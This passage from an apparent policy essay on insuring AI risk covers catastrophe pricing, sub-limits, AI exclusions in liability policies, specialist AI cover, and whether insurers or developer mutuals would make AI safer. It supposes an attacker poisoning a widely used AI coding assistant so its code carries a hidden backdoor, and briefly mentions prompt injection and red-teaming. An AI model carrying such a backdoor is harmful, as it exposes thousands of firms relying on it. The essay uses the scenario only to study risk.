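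premium = (1 + θ) × expected loss + λ × average loss in the worst 5% of cases

Here θ is a margin and λ sets the charge for very bad outcomes. The formula has no term for ambiguity about the probabilities, which is a serious omission for a rare loss that hits many policyholders at once. Suppose a policy pays either its full limit or nothing, and the chance that it pays is below 1 in 20. The average loss in the worst 5% of cases is then 20 times the expected loss. For a $1 million policy, that average is $200,000 if the chance is 1 in 100 and $2,000 if it is 1 in 10,000. An insurer that misjudges the probability therefore gets both parts of the premium wrong by the same factor.

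Xu and colleagues' pricing method looks more promising for independent losses. It prices each job an AI agent does using a log of the agent's actions, the value of the assets it can reach and the terms of the policy. On a simulated portfolio, the average pricing error was $569, compared with $17,700 when each product had a single price. The simulated losses follow rules that the researchers wrote, so real claims would probably be harder to predict. For failures caused by a common model update, they say insurers also need limits, reinsurance, exclusions or a public backstop.

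### A limit that needs no probability

In August 2026, the reinsurer Gen Re used an invented insurer to explain how policy wording can cap a loss whose probability nobody knows. The insurer sells 10,000 cyber policies at an average of $15,000 a year, for $150 million in annual premiums. Each policy pays up to $2 million. About 2% of policyholders have an ordinary incident each year, such as ransomware on one network, at an average cost of $250,000. These claims come to about $50 million a year, and the insurer can predict them from its own records.

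Suppose programmers at 4,000 of an insurer's client firms use the same AI coding assistant, and someone poisons the underlying model so that the code it recommends contains a hidden backdoor. If attackers used the backdoor at all 4,000 firms at once, the insurer could owe $8 billion, more than 50 years of premiums. No insurer has a record of such an event from which to estimate its probability.

The insurer can instead add a sub-limit, which is a lower maximum for one kind of loss. If each policy pays at most $100,000 for losses from a shared software source, the insurer owes at most $400 million, however likely those losses turn out to be.

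The sub-limit also reduces how much the expected cost varies with an insurer's estimate of the probability. If the chance of the backdoor attack has the same range as in the worked case, the full $2 million of cover has an expected cost of $200 to $20,000 a year for each exposed firm. The higher figure exceeds the average premium. With the sub-limit, the range is $10 to $1,000, so even an insurer that assumed the highest probability could afford to offer the cover.

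The insurer needs to know which firms depend on the assistant to calculate the $400 million. If it doesn't, it can multiply the sub-limit by all 10,000 policies to get a ceiling of $1 billion. The industry's model clause for cyber policies helps because it defines a widespread event by the number of outside computer systems affected. The suggested number is five, but insurers can change it.

Reinsurers limit their exposure in a similar way. Gen Re explains that most cyber reinsurers take a fixed share of an insurer's premiums and losses, and that many cap their payments at around 300% of the premiums they receive. In the example, the $400 million and the $50 million of ordinary claims together equal 300% of premiums. A reinsurer that took half of the premiums and losses would pay $225 million, and the insurer would pay the other $225 million. If the insurer had no sub-limit, the reinsurer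 would still pay only $225 million, and the insurer would owe more than $7.8 billion.

Under the sub-limit, up to $7.6 billion of losses falls first on the 4,000 firms, at up to $1.9 million each. If some of them fail, their customers and lenders bear part of it too.

However, the insurer could never have paid much of the original $8 billion of cover. Suppose it had $600 million to pay claims in addition to the reinsurance. Without the sub-limit, it would fail, and every claimant would receive about 10 cents on the dollar. Firms hit through the coding assistant would get about $205,000 each instead of $100,000, but a firm with an ordinary $250,000 ransomware claim would get only about $26,000. The sub-limit therefore protects policyholders whose losses are unrelated to the shared assistant, but it reduces payouts to those who use it.

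### Policies that do not mention AI

Most business policies contain no such limit for AI. The insurance broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risks fall under silent coverage, in policies that neither mention nor exclude AI, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports a similar figure from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which describes the exposure as largely unpriced. Both companies gain when worried businesses buy dedicated AI cover, and some people in the industry call the warnings overblown.

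Under silent coverage, the insurer may have to pay for a risk it never charged for, and the policyholder may discover after a loss that the insurer disputes the claim. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces many of these disputes to causation. If a lawyer files a citation that an AI system invented, the relevant policy differs depending on whether the system is treated as the cause of the loss, the tool the lawyer used, a product that failed or merely part of the background.

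RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson, is the most detailed study of insurers' positions. It examines AI incidents, American lawsuits, state laws and the policy forms that insurers file with state regulators. Misinformation was the most common type of incident, while lawsuits mostly concerned intellectual property. Most insurers did not mention AI in their policies, while others excluded it or expressly covered it.

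The evidence that some insurers exclude AI losses is firmer than the evidence that others have policies silent on them. Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, explains that the researchers identified the first group directly from filings but inferred the second by elimination. The filings cover only the admitted market, meaning state-licensed insurers whose policy forms state regulators review. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, says that policies silent on AI could lead to disputes over cyber, professional liability and other third-party claims.

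RAND also identifies five ways AI losses could accumulate across lines of insurance. This is harder to control than the loss in Gen Re's example, which involves only cyber policies. The payments defect in the worked case might lead to a professional liability claim against an accountant, a crime claim by a bank and a shareholder lawsuit against the directors of a third company. An insurer that had capped its cyber losses at $100,000 a policy could still owe the full limit on each of these other policies.

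Gallagher Re warns in a paper that a flaw in a widely used model could cause claims in many industries and countries at once (Bolivar, *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*). Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* gives the example of an AI-enabled attack that could spread through a shared vendor. The insurer Allianz Commercial also points to losses that AI does not cause but makes worse, because a business relies on AI and has no adequate fallback (IT-Online, *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026)).

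### Exclusions on file and exclusions in use

The Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy forms for American insurers. Its generative-AI exclusions took effect in January 2026 and apply to commercial general liability policies, which cover injury and damage that a business causes to other people. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three versions:

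- **CG 40 47** excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, a category that includes defamation.
- **CG 40 48** excludes only personal and advertising injury.
- **CG 35 08** excludes bodily injury and property damage from cover for a business's products and completed work.

The forms define generative AI as a machine-based system, trained on data, that can create content or responses such as text, images or code, according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. To be excluded, a claim need only "arise out of" such a system. If a building contractor used AI only for one estimate, the broadest form might still exclude a later claim to which that estimate contributed.

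The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote a broader exclusion for policies covering directors' liability, professional errors and fiduciary liability. It applies to the use or development of AI and to a policyholder's failure to identify AI content that someone else produced.

An exclusion affects a policyholder only after the insurer files the form with a state regulator, the filing takes effect, and the insurer attaches the form to that policyholder's policy. Counts of filings are therefore weak evidence of how many policies contain an exclusion. By 31 July 2026, the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage had found 4,078 state-level records of generative-AI exclusions, 2,369 of them in force (Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). An insurer that files in many states can appear many times in these records. Bloomberg Law describes the same 2,369 as exclusions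 that insurers had filed for general liability policies, and calls the rollout limited so far.

Regulators approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI losses, according to reporting by The Information cited in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Speakers at an industry presentation thought regulators saw the exclusions as an ordinary tool for managing risk, according to Big I's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*.

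Some insurers with approved exclusions may never use them. AIG said it had "no plans to implement them at this time" (Futurism's *Insurance Companies Are Terrified to Cover AI*), and later explained that it adopts Verisk's standard forms automatically. Chubb also has the option of using the exclusions. A Verisk vice-president who helped write them told Insurance Journal in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them.

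Marsh, the largest insurance broker, objected to the exclusions in October 2026. Nick Studer, who heads its brokerage business, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" that increased uncertainty and disputes. Marsh said it would advise clients to seek cover elsewhere if an insurer imposed AI exclusions, and its size gives insurers reason to take that threat seriously. Studer accepted in the same letter that AI agents and autonomous decisions create "genuinely novel exposures" that insurers, brokers and clients need to manage together, so Marsh's objection is weakest for the kind of failure in the worked case.

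Verisk argues for exclusions on the grounds that an underwriter who cannot exclude one unpredictable risk might refuse to insure the business at all. This is persuasive for a defect that could affect thousands of policyholders at once, but much less so for a contractor's single bad estimate, which resembles the human errors that insurers already cover. The standard forms don't distinguish between these cases, whereas a sub-limit for widespread events would.

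### Cover that names AI

There is a small market for affirmative coverage, which expressly covers AI losses. Munich Re offers up to $50 million for errors by AI models, according to Hindustan Times. CSIS reports that limits on specialist policies are generally no higher than $25 million to $50 million per insured business. Sellers include Armilla, Testudo and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, all linked to the Lloyd's of London insurance market. In June 2026, the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines.

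AI insurance products cover different risks. Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products, existing types of policy and exclusions. Munich Re concentrated on models whose performance declines over time, Armilla on false outputs and wider liability, and the cyber insurer Coalition on deepfakes. The comparison relied largely on insurers' public claims about their cover, including marketing. Actual policies may be narrower, so the researchers treat their count of affirmative cover as an upper bound.

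Bloomberg Law gives examples of such gaps. Some products insure only the models a business has listed in advance, and only for the stated use. Others exclude any system whose workings the business cannot explain, which could rule out most uses of a frontier model. A deployer could therefore buy AI insurance and still have no cover for the defect in the worked case.

Small policy limits cap an insurer's loss from any one customer, but they don't protect it when one event causes losses for many customers. If each of the 4,000 deployers had a $50 million policy, insurers would have promised up to $200 billion in cover. In the worked case, all 4,000 would claim $15 million at once. Each claim would fall within its policy's limit, so insurers would owe the full $60 billion. The specialist market can offer these limits now partly because few businesses buy the policies.

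### What developers can buy

Developers have more money to spend on insurance, but their exposure is far larger. In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Bipasha Dey of Reuters wrote that another person familiar with the policy said the amount was significantly lower. Everyone the Financial Times spoke to agreed that the cover fell far short of the potential losses from multibillion-dollar lawsuits. The $300 million limit in the worked case is therefore at the high end of the reported figures for OpenAI's cover in 2025.

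A single lawsuit can cost an AI developer several times its insurance cover. A judge provisionally approved Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors whose work it had used. Anthropic was using some of its own funds to cover potential settlements, and OpenAI considered setting aside investors' money.

In the filing for its share sale, Anthropic warned that any single insurer, and potentially "the insurance industry in the aggregate", might lack enough capacity or expertise after a catastrophic AI incident, National Law Review reports. It also said it might not be able to buy some AI cover on reasonable terms, or at all. Companies selling shares have good legal reasons to disclose every risk they can think of, so these warnings don't reliably show how much insurers could pay.

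People who sell insurance nevertheless say much the same. The chief executive of Testudo told the Wall Street Journal that the largest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of liability cover if it existed. Kevin Kalinich of Aon said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not an upstream failure that hits thousands of businesses (aicentral, in *The coverage gap*). The loss in the worked case is at least 120 times the amount he said insurers could absorb.

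### Taking $4 billion out of the worked case

If insurers exclude AI from the deployers' policies, the worked case has $4 billion less cover. Who bears that uninsured amount depends on the liability rule. The calculation for several liability uses the same 70% and 30% division as before.

| Who is liable | Victims left unpaid with the cover | Victims left unpaid without it | Who bears the missing $4 billion |
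|---|---|---|---|
| Deployers alone | $36 billion | $40 billion | Victims |
| Developer alone | $39.7 billion | $39.7 billion | Nobody, because the policies paid nothing |
| Both, severally | $21.7 billion | $21.7 billion | Deployers |
| Both, jointly and severally | $15.7 billion | $19.7 billion | Victims |

Under several liability, each deployer owes $4.5 million and has $5 million, so it can pay without insurance, but the exclusion leaves it with $500,000 instead of $1.5 million. Under joint and several liability, the deployers have already lost everything they own, so victims bear the entire $4 billion loss from the exclusion. A $100,000 sub-limit like Gen Re's would leave victims only slightly better off than a full exclusion, lowering the unpaid sum from $19.7 billion to $19.3 billion.

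The type of policy matters as much as the exclusion. General liability policies mainly cover bodily injury and property damage, not the financial loss that misdirected payments cause. Verisk's exclusions for those policies would probably change little in this case, because the policies would not have paid anyway. An exclusion like Berkley's in professional liability policies is a much greater threat to the $4 billion.

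### Whether the gap will close

Many insurers expect AI to follow the path of cyber risk. Older policies did not mention cyberattacks. After the 2017 NotPetya attack led to claims under these policies, Lloyd's pressed its insurers to cover or exclude such losses explicitly. A separate cyber insurance market offered the cover that other policies removed. National Law Review argues that AI is already going the same way, since insurers are both drafting AI exclusions and selling AI policies.

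The comparison with cyber insurance is encouraging, but CSIS points out that the cyber market took about 20 years to mature. Businesses could already buy separate cyber policies when the standard general liability forms excluded cyber losses, but for AI, Trades Coverage found no admitted product that replaces the cover contractors may be losing.

Insurers also have few claims to learn from. IT-Online reports that Allianz is tracking AI-related cases that could cost the industry around $100 million, too little to put AI among the 20 largest causes of commercial losses. Allianz thinks this understates the exposure, because insurers may record AI losses under older categories such as cyber or product liability. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits, few of which involve businesses that use AI. Reported incidents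 are increasing quickly, but the insurance economist Martin Eling cautions that this also reflects wider use of AI and changes in reporting (Homeland Security News Wire, *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*).

CSIS calls the problem structural, citing work by the Geneva Association, an insurance research body, that applied nine standard tests of insurability to generative AI. CSIS says generative AI fails outright on the maximum possible loss, the frequency of losses and the information available to insurers, and that most of the other tests are hard to meet. Insurers often cannot see which models a business uses or how it controls them. The Geneva Association also found hints of adverse selection, because heavy users of generative AI and firms that had suffered serious incidents tended to be more interested in insurance.

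Some of these failures look temporary. Insurers can learn more about their customers through inspections, and they will gradually learn from claims how often ordinary AI errors occur. Eling considers operational errors with clear causes and limited losses manageable, but finds failures that hit many organisations at once much harder to insure. Time alone will not reduce the maximum loss, which grows as more businesses adopt the same model.

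The cyber insurance market supports this distinction. After two decades, cyber insurers still limit what they pay for widespread events, and Lloyd's requires standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks. If AI insurance matures in the same way, a deployer will probably be able to insure its own agent's mistakes, but the worked case will remain mostly uninsured.

Greater variety among AI models would do more to change that. If the 4,000 deployers, each with a $1 million policy, were divided equally among ten models with unrelated defects, one defect would cost insurers $400 million instead of $4 billion. Kalinich thought insurers could absorb a loss of that size from a single company. But three providers account for more than 80% of deployments, so such variety is a long way off.

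## Whether insurers make AI safer

An insurer that pays for a customer's mistakes saves money when the customer makes fewer of them, so it may push the customer to be more careful. But insurance also gives the customer less reason to be careful (moral hazard), so moving a loss to an insurer lowers total harm only if the insurer's efforts outweigh this effect. In the earlier three-party example, giving insurers a share of a common loss cost more than it saved, so the best remaining reason to involve them would be that they prevent losses.

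### What cover does to the incentive to take care

Suppose a deployer's own mistake could cause $4 million of harm, and a $20,000 precaution lowers the yearly chance of that harm from 2 in 100 to 1 in 100. The developer in the worked case can still spend $100 million a year to cut the chance of the $60 billion loss from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200. The table shows how much each company's precaution would save it a year, before subtracting the precaution's cost, if insurers cover the whole loss and charge only for expected claims.

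| Precaution | No insurance | Full cover, insurer cannot see the precaution | Full cover, premium reflects the precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer's, costing $20,000 | $40,000 | $0 | $40,000 |
| Developer's, costing $100 million | $100 million | $0 | $300 million |

The deployer can afford to pay for its mistake, so it already has the right incentive without insurance. Insurance weakens that incentive, and even an insurer that monitors the deployer closely can only restore it. The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz made a similar objection in 2022 to the idea that insurers act as private regulators. They argued that insurers mostly limit the extra losses that insurance encourages.

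The developer has only $20 billion to lose, so an insurer that monitors its precautions would triple the developer's incentive to take care by charging for the whole $60 billion. Insurance can therefore improve on liability only where companies would otherwise take too little care.

Trout (2025) develops a general theory on this point in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an AI insurance firm, but says the company did not fund the research.

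### How insurers can influence their customers

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue are more hopeful than Abraham and Schwarcz. In a paper condensed as the Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, they argue that good regulation needs information, that government regulators have no general advantage in getting it, and that regulators' pay doesn't depend on results. Insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk, and they have several ways to act on what they learn.

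A deductible leaves part of each loss with the customer. With a $500,000 deductible, the precaution above would save the deployer only $5,000 a year, so the deployer would not spend $20,000 on it. The deductible would have to exceed $2 million, half the loss, to make the precaution worthwhile for the deployer. Abraham and Schwarcz object that a deductible is an absence of insurance, so insurers deserve no credit for its effects. Trout replies that even small deductibles can change behaviour more than their size suggests.

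An insurer can also charge careful customers less if it can identify them. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers only the nuclear power industry, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums based on what it finds. An AI insurer could pay specialists to attack a model in search of harmful behaviour, a practice called red-teaming. Trout (2026) points out in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that red-teaming a live AI system is fairly cheap, unlike stress-testing a nuclear plant.

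AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticises schemes in which developers choose and pay their own certifiers, and proposes compulsory insurance instead. A certifier that approves a dangerous model risks its reputation, but an insurer that does so also has to pay claims.

Insurers can require a safeguard even when they cannot price the risk that remains. Cyber insurers often insist on multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Trout suggests that AI insurers could require protection against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads. If the customer breaks the terms of the policy, the insurer may refuse to pay. That threat encourages care, but a refusal would leave victims uncompensated if the customer could not pay them itself.

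Refusing to insure a company stops a dangerous activity only if a law, a lender or a customer requires insurance. CSIS argues that American insurers currently influence AI mostly by withdrawing cover, and don't set standards that a business could meet to regain it. A deployer that finds an AI exclusion in its policy learns nothing about how to use AI more safely.

Insurers can fund safety research or lobby for stricter laws. American car insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959, nearly a decade before the federal government acted, according to Trout, Dattani and Kvist in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. The institute developed crash ratings and lobbied for airbags. A few large insurers can agree to pay for such work far more easily than millions of drivers can. But Abraham and Schwarcz point out that competition may discourage it. If one insurer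 pays to make its customers safer, a rival that paid nothing can offer them a lower premium.

### Where Trout expects insurance to work

Trout's theory has two stages. The first looks for reasons why companies take too little care without insurance, and he finds several in frontier AI:

- Safety research costs a lot up front, and competitors can use the results for free.
- Developers are racing for market share, which may reward more capable models sooner than safer ones.
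- A disaster at one developer could damage the whole industry's reputation, so each would prefer the others to pay for preventing it.
- People tend to neglect rare disasters, and the developer most willing to race ahead may be the one that most underestimates the danger.

He is less consistent about insolvency. He finds little evidence in his 2025 article that the largest developers would be unable to pay damages, but his 2026 essay lists insolvency among the reasons liability fails. Both can be true, since a company that could survive a $60 billion loss might not survive a $300 billion one. But this means his case for insuring the richest developers rests mainly on the other reasons.

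Insurers cannot solve all of those problems either. If releasing a model first is worth more than releasing it safely, an accurate premium does not change that. Trout expects insurers to set a minimum level of safety in such races, but not to achieve the ideal level.

The second stage considers whether insurers will make the effort and whether it will succeed. Trout finds that this depends on four things.

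| | Insurers tend to prevent more losses | Insurers tend to prevent fewer losses |
|---|---|---|
| Policyholder | A few large companies with good records | Many consumers or small businesses |
| Risk | One large loss could threaten the insurer | Harm appears decades later, or criminals adapt to defences |
| Insurer | A specialist, or a mutual | A compensation fund that charges everyone the same rate |
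| Market | One or a few insurers keep the benefits of their research | Insurers compete by underpricing the risk |

Even Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialised insurers can be good at reducing losses, according to Trout.

Whether an insurer gains from safety research also depends on the liability rule. Under negligence, courts often judge a company's care against normal industry practice. An insurer that covered the whole industry could save money by keeping that standard low, so it might avoid research that would raise it. Under strict liability, the insurer pays for covered accidents whatever the standard, so it gains from any research that prevents them cheaply. This is one reason Trout prefers strict liability.

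He expects insurance to improve safety most when it covers catastrophic harm to outsiders, and he counts rare losses above $100 million as catastrophic. Strangers, unlike customers, cannot punish a company for an unsafe product by leaving or paying less. A company can also learn what it is doing wrong from small, frequent accidents, but it may operate for years without a rare one. An insurer with a large sum at stake has to study the causes of a disaster in advance rather than wait for claims.

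This is a good account of where extra care would be most valuable, but weaker evidence that insurers can produce it. Trout acknowledges that insurers are least willing to cover these losses. His case studies also suggest that insurers price catastrophes reasonably well only when they know what to look for. Life insurers had modelled pandemics before COVID-19 and coped fairly well with the deaths, but insurers that covered business interruption had not recognised how exposed they were and suffered large losses.

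### The mandate Trout proposes

Trout doubts that developers will buy enough catastrophe cover voluntarily or that insurers will offer it, so he proposes a law that requires it. He thinks a broader mandate would achieve little.

| | Broad mandate | Trout's preferred mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy cover | Many developers and deployers | A few frontier developers |
| Harm covered | Many kinds, including small losses | Specified catastrophes |
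| Policy limit | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may exclude catastrophes | Insurers may not exclude dangers such as infrastructure failures and biological weapons |
| Who may insure | Almost any insurer | A financially strong insurer, but not a pure captive |

A pure captive is a subsidiary that insures only its parent company. Google and Microsoft already have captives, and Trout expects them to use these to meet any legal insurance requirement that allowed it. The parent would then still judge its own safety and pay for its own losses.

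Insurers suggested to Trout that they would charge about 6% to 10% of the policy limit for a few hundred million dollars of cover. He expects the private market to fail to supply cover much above $500 million, so he would encourage developers to form a mutual insurer. If they did not, the government could make insurers provide the cover together through a joint underwriting association, a pool for risks that the normal market refuses. Either body would probably be the only seller of such cover, so it would keep more of the benefit of its safety research.

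The $2 billion limit is about 3% of the loss in the worked case. The developer's precaution would save society $300 million a year in expected harm but would save the insurer only $10 million in expected claims. The insurer would have little reason to fund expensive research unless it feared for its own survival.

The developer's incentive would barely change if the insurer charged only for expected claims. The $100 million precaution would cut its premium from $20 million to $10 million, and so save it $110 million a year instead of $100 million. If the premium were 10% of the policy limit, or $200 million, and also halved, the precaution would save the developer $200 million. A high premium would thus encourage much more care, but one attraction of a mutual is that it would charge less.

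The policy would create little moral hazard for the $60 billion loss, because the developer would still lose everything. The moral hazard would be greater for smaller losses. If a failure cost $1 billion, the policy paid all of it, and the insurer could not see the developer's precautions, the developer would lose its financial reason to take them.

### What happened with cyber insurance

*Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that governments have already tried relying on insurers to improve cybersecurity, with disappointing results. In October 2012, the U.S. Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. Officials and businesses hoped that insurers would use claims to learn which safeguards worked, then offer discounts to companies that used them. The market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff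 conclude that it did little to improve security.

One problem was that cyber insurers lacked data. American companies had to report breaches of personal data but not most other attacks, which many kept secret. Attackers also changed their methods, so past claims were a poor guide to future ones. Insurers did not foresee the sharp rise in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and they responded by doubling or tripling many customers' premiums.

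Insurers also found it hard to tell which customers were secure. They relied on long questionnaires, but a company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication while some of its old accounts lacked it. An insurer that insisted on inspecting more closely might lose the customer to a less demanding rival. Most premiums therefore depended on a company's revenue and industry, so better security often earned no discount.

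The most worrying problem arose after an attack. Schwarcz and Wolff's *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) explains that insurers supplied lawyers to oversee the investigation, and that these lawyers sometimes did not want anyone to record which safeguards had been in place, because victims might use the record in court. Legal costs were high enough to make avoiding a record tempting. In a 2015 study the paper cites, the average breached company spent $1.07 million on legal costs, slightly more than the $990,000 it spent on detecting and investigating the breach.

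The same could happen with the defect in the worked case. Suppose one deployer noticed a few misdirected payments early, and its insurer's lawyers discouraged a written investigation. That might protect the deployer in court, but the other 3,999 deployers would miss a warning.

This history explains why cyber insurers struggled to improve security, but it cannot show how secure their customers would have been without insurance. Schwarcz and Wolff also acknowledge that AI risks differ from cyber risks. AI can cause harm by accident, and accidents should in theory be easier to predict than an intelligent attacker's actions. But AI losses fall under many types of policy, so insurers have less chance to build expertise in one place. Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to require incident reports, audits and tests early, without waiting for insurers. The United States passed a general reporting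 law for cyberattacks only in 2022, ten years after the meeting.

### Trout's reply

Trout replied in January 2026 that cyber insurers have recently improved. Some now scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying on an annual questionnaire, and insurers have come to agree on a few essential safeguards. He thinks AI insurers should use similar methods from the start.

He also argues that crude premiums can reduce harm. A premium based on how widely a company releases its models doesn't reward the company for making them safer, but it does make a wider release more expensive. As an earlier example showed, a premium that covers the full expected harm can lead a developer to withhold a model that does more harm than good. This is an advantage, but a premium that doesn't fall when a developer takes precautions could also keep a safer model off the market.

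Cyber insurers' profits are not evidence that their customers became safer, because insurers can also stay profitable by raising premiums and covering less, and cyber insurers have done both. Trout cites the profits as evidence that cyber insurers can price risk well overall. In 2017, their claims came to only 32.4% of premiums, although the NotPetya attack caused about $3 billion of insured losses across the industry.

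Trout largely agrees with his critics about the role of lawyers. His remedies are mandatory disclosure and strict liability for catastrophes, which would give companies less to gain from hiding their carelessness. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether a well-designed law could create better insurers than the market has produced so far.

### Evidence from other kinds of insurance

Trout draws on several older insurance markets for evidence that insurers can prevent losses.

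| | Reported improvement | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace injuries | Injury rates fell 50% from 1926 to 1945 | Employers' new liability, the Depression and changes in industry |
| Road deaths | Deaths per mile fell 90% over the 20th century | Better roads, medicine and government rules |
| Nuclear power | Critical incidents fell by more than 90% | Government regulation and operating experience |
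| Monitored drivers | Drivers who accepted monitoring became 30% safer | Drivers chose whether to take part |

The first three figures show that safety improved while insurers were active, but not how much insurers contributed. American states made employers liable for workplace injuries in the 1910s, which would have given even an uninsured employer a reason to protect workers. Car insurers founded their research institute in 1959, so it could not have contributed to the improvement in the first half of the century.

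The result for monitored drivers is better evidence. In the study, safer drivers were more likely to accept monitoring in return for a possible discount, but those who accepted also drove more safely afterwards. Drivers who refused might have responded differently to monitoring. Drivers can also slow down more easily than developers can find and fix an unknown defect.

Insurers plausibly reduced fire and electrical hazards, but their effect is less well measured. Trout and colleagues describe how Philadelphia's first fire insurer, founded in 1752, encouraged people to build in brick. Later insurers funded Underwriters' Laboratories, which tests and certifies electrical products. The article gives no figures for how many fires either the insurer or the laboratory prevented.

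Studies of pollution insurance come closest to supporting Trout's emphasis on catastrophes. His review finds that insurance for small, frequent pollution sometimes increased that pollution and at best reduced it slightly, while insurance for severe events, such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks, seems to have made those events less common. But inspectors don't know what a hidden defect in an AI model looks like, as they do with a leaking tank.

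Other research that Trout cites is less favourable. A 2004 study by Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found strong evidence that car insurance creates moral hazard. Another study found that insurers covering employers against discrimination claims focused more on helping them avoid lawsuits than on improving the workplace.

Insurers may still help by estimating dangers more accurately than others do. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers expected a serious incident about once in every 400 reactor-years, while a government report estimated once in 20,000. For 100 reactors, those rates mean one incident every four years and one every 200 years. Trout says the insurers' estimate was right to within about a factor of ten. An equally accurate estimate would be very useful in the worked case, where the highest probability is 100 times the lowest. However, this is a single success, and Trout, who chose it,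 favours insurance.

### What AI insurers have shown so far

AIUC develops technical standards, including AIUC-1 for AI agents, as well as audits and risk models that insurers can use to price AI risks. Trout and two of AIUC's founders, Rajiv Dattani and Rune Kvist, argue that even a small policy could make AI safer. Large businesses often want an AI start-up to have insurance before they buy from it, and the start-up must adopt the insurer's safeguards to get covered. This seems more likely to work for start-ups than for the largest developers, whose models businesses already buy without such insurance.

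The founders' article contains no claims data. A successful audit shows that safeguards met a standard when someone checked them, but only a comparison of losses can show whether certified companies cause less harm. That comparison would need a lot of data. Suppose 2% of companies have an ordinary AI loss each year and certification cuts this by 30%, to 1.4%. A study would have to follow about 7,300 certified companies and as many uncertified ones for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

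A clear difference in losses between certified and uncertified companies might only mean that careful companies were more likely to seek certification. An insurer could avoid this problem by introducing a new requirement for randomly chosen customers first, then comparing their losses with those of its other customers.

Claims data will never reveal much about the defect in the worked case, because the first loss would affect all 4,000 deployers. For that kind of danger, the useful evidence would be how often insurers' tests find serious faults that developers missed, and whether developers fix them before release.

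## Sharing losses among developers and with investors

Even if victims in the worked case can sue the developer and every deployer for the whole $60 billion, they still cannot recover $15.7 billion of it. Other frontier developers and financial investors have that much money, but ordinary liability law gives victims no claim on either. Developers could agree to insure one another, or a law could make them pay when a rival cannot. Investors could also take on the risk in return for interest.

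### A mutual of frontier developers

The members of a mutual own it, so in effect they insure one another. Each pays a yearly premium, and whatever the mutual doesn't spend on claims and expenses goes into a reserve. If a loss exceeds the reserve, the mutual can charge its members an additional amount, known as a call or retrospective premium.

Suppose the developer in the worked case and five others form a mutual that covers each of them for up to $15 billion of liability. Each pays $300 million a year and agrees to pay up to ten times that, or $3 billion, if the mutual calls for more money. If the defect causes its losses before the mutual has built a reserve, the other five pay $3 billion each, and the unpaid sum falls from $15.7 billion to $0.7 billion. After five years without a claim, the mutual would have collected $9 billion in premiums. Ignoring expenses and investment income, it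 would then need to call for only $1.2 billion from each of the other five.

A reserve is safer for victims than a promise to pay, but it is expensive. If tying up capital costs 5% a year, as in earlier examples, a $15 billion reserve costs $750 million a year, while calls on members cost them very little until something goes wrong.

In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026) propose a mutual that would enforce safety standards, review members' incidents and pool money for safety research. They argue that courts are slow, and that most cases end in settlements drafted by lawyers rather than in expert investigations into what went wrong. A member that might have to pay $3 billion for a rival's next failure would want such an investigation. The three authors' company, AIUC, could win business from a mutual.

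Competitors can run an insurer together. Friedman (2025) points out in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* that many of the largest American law firms do so even though they could buy cover elsewhere. But law firms' mistakes are mostly unrelated, and there are many more large law firms than frontier developers.

### The nuclear precedent

The closest precedent is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), founded in 1980 after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. It insures every nuclear power plant in the United States and some abroad, according to Wikipedia's *Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited*. Its policies cover outages, damage and contamination, according to *A.M. Best Affirms NEIL's Financial Strength and Issuer Credit Ratings*. These are mainly members' own losses, and the public claims under a separate scheme. NEIL is therefore evidence that an industry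 can share its own losses, but not that it would voluntarily compensate the public.

NEIL has a contractual right to call for ten times each member's annual premium, and it can suspend distributions to policyholders. Its panel of nuclear engineers also works with members to prevent losses, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *AM Best Affirms Credit Ratings of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited and Subsidiaries*.

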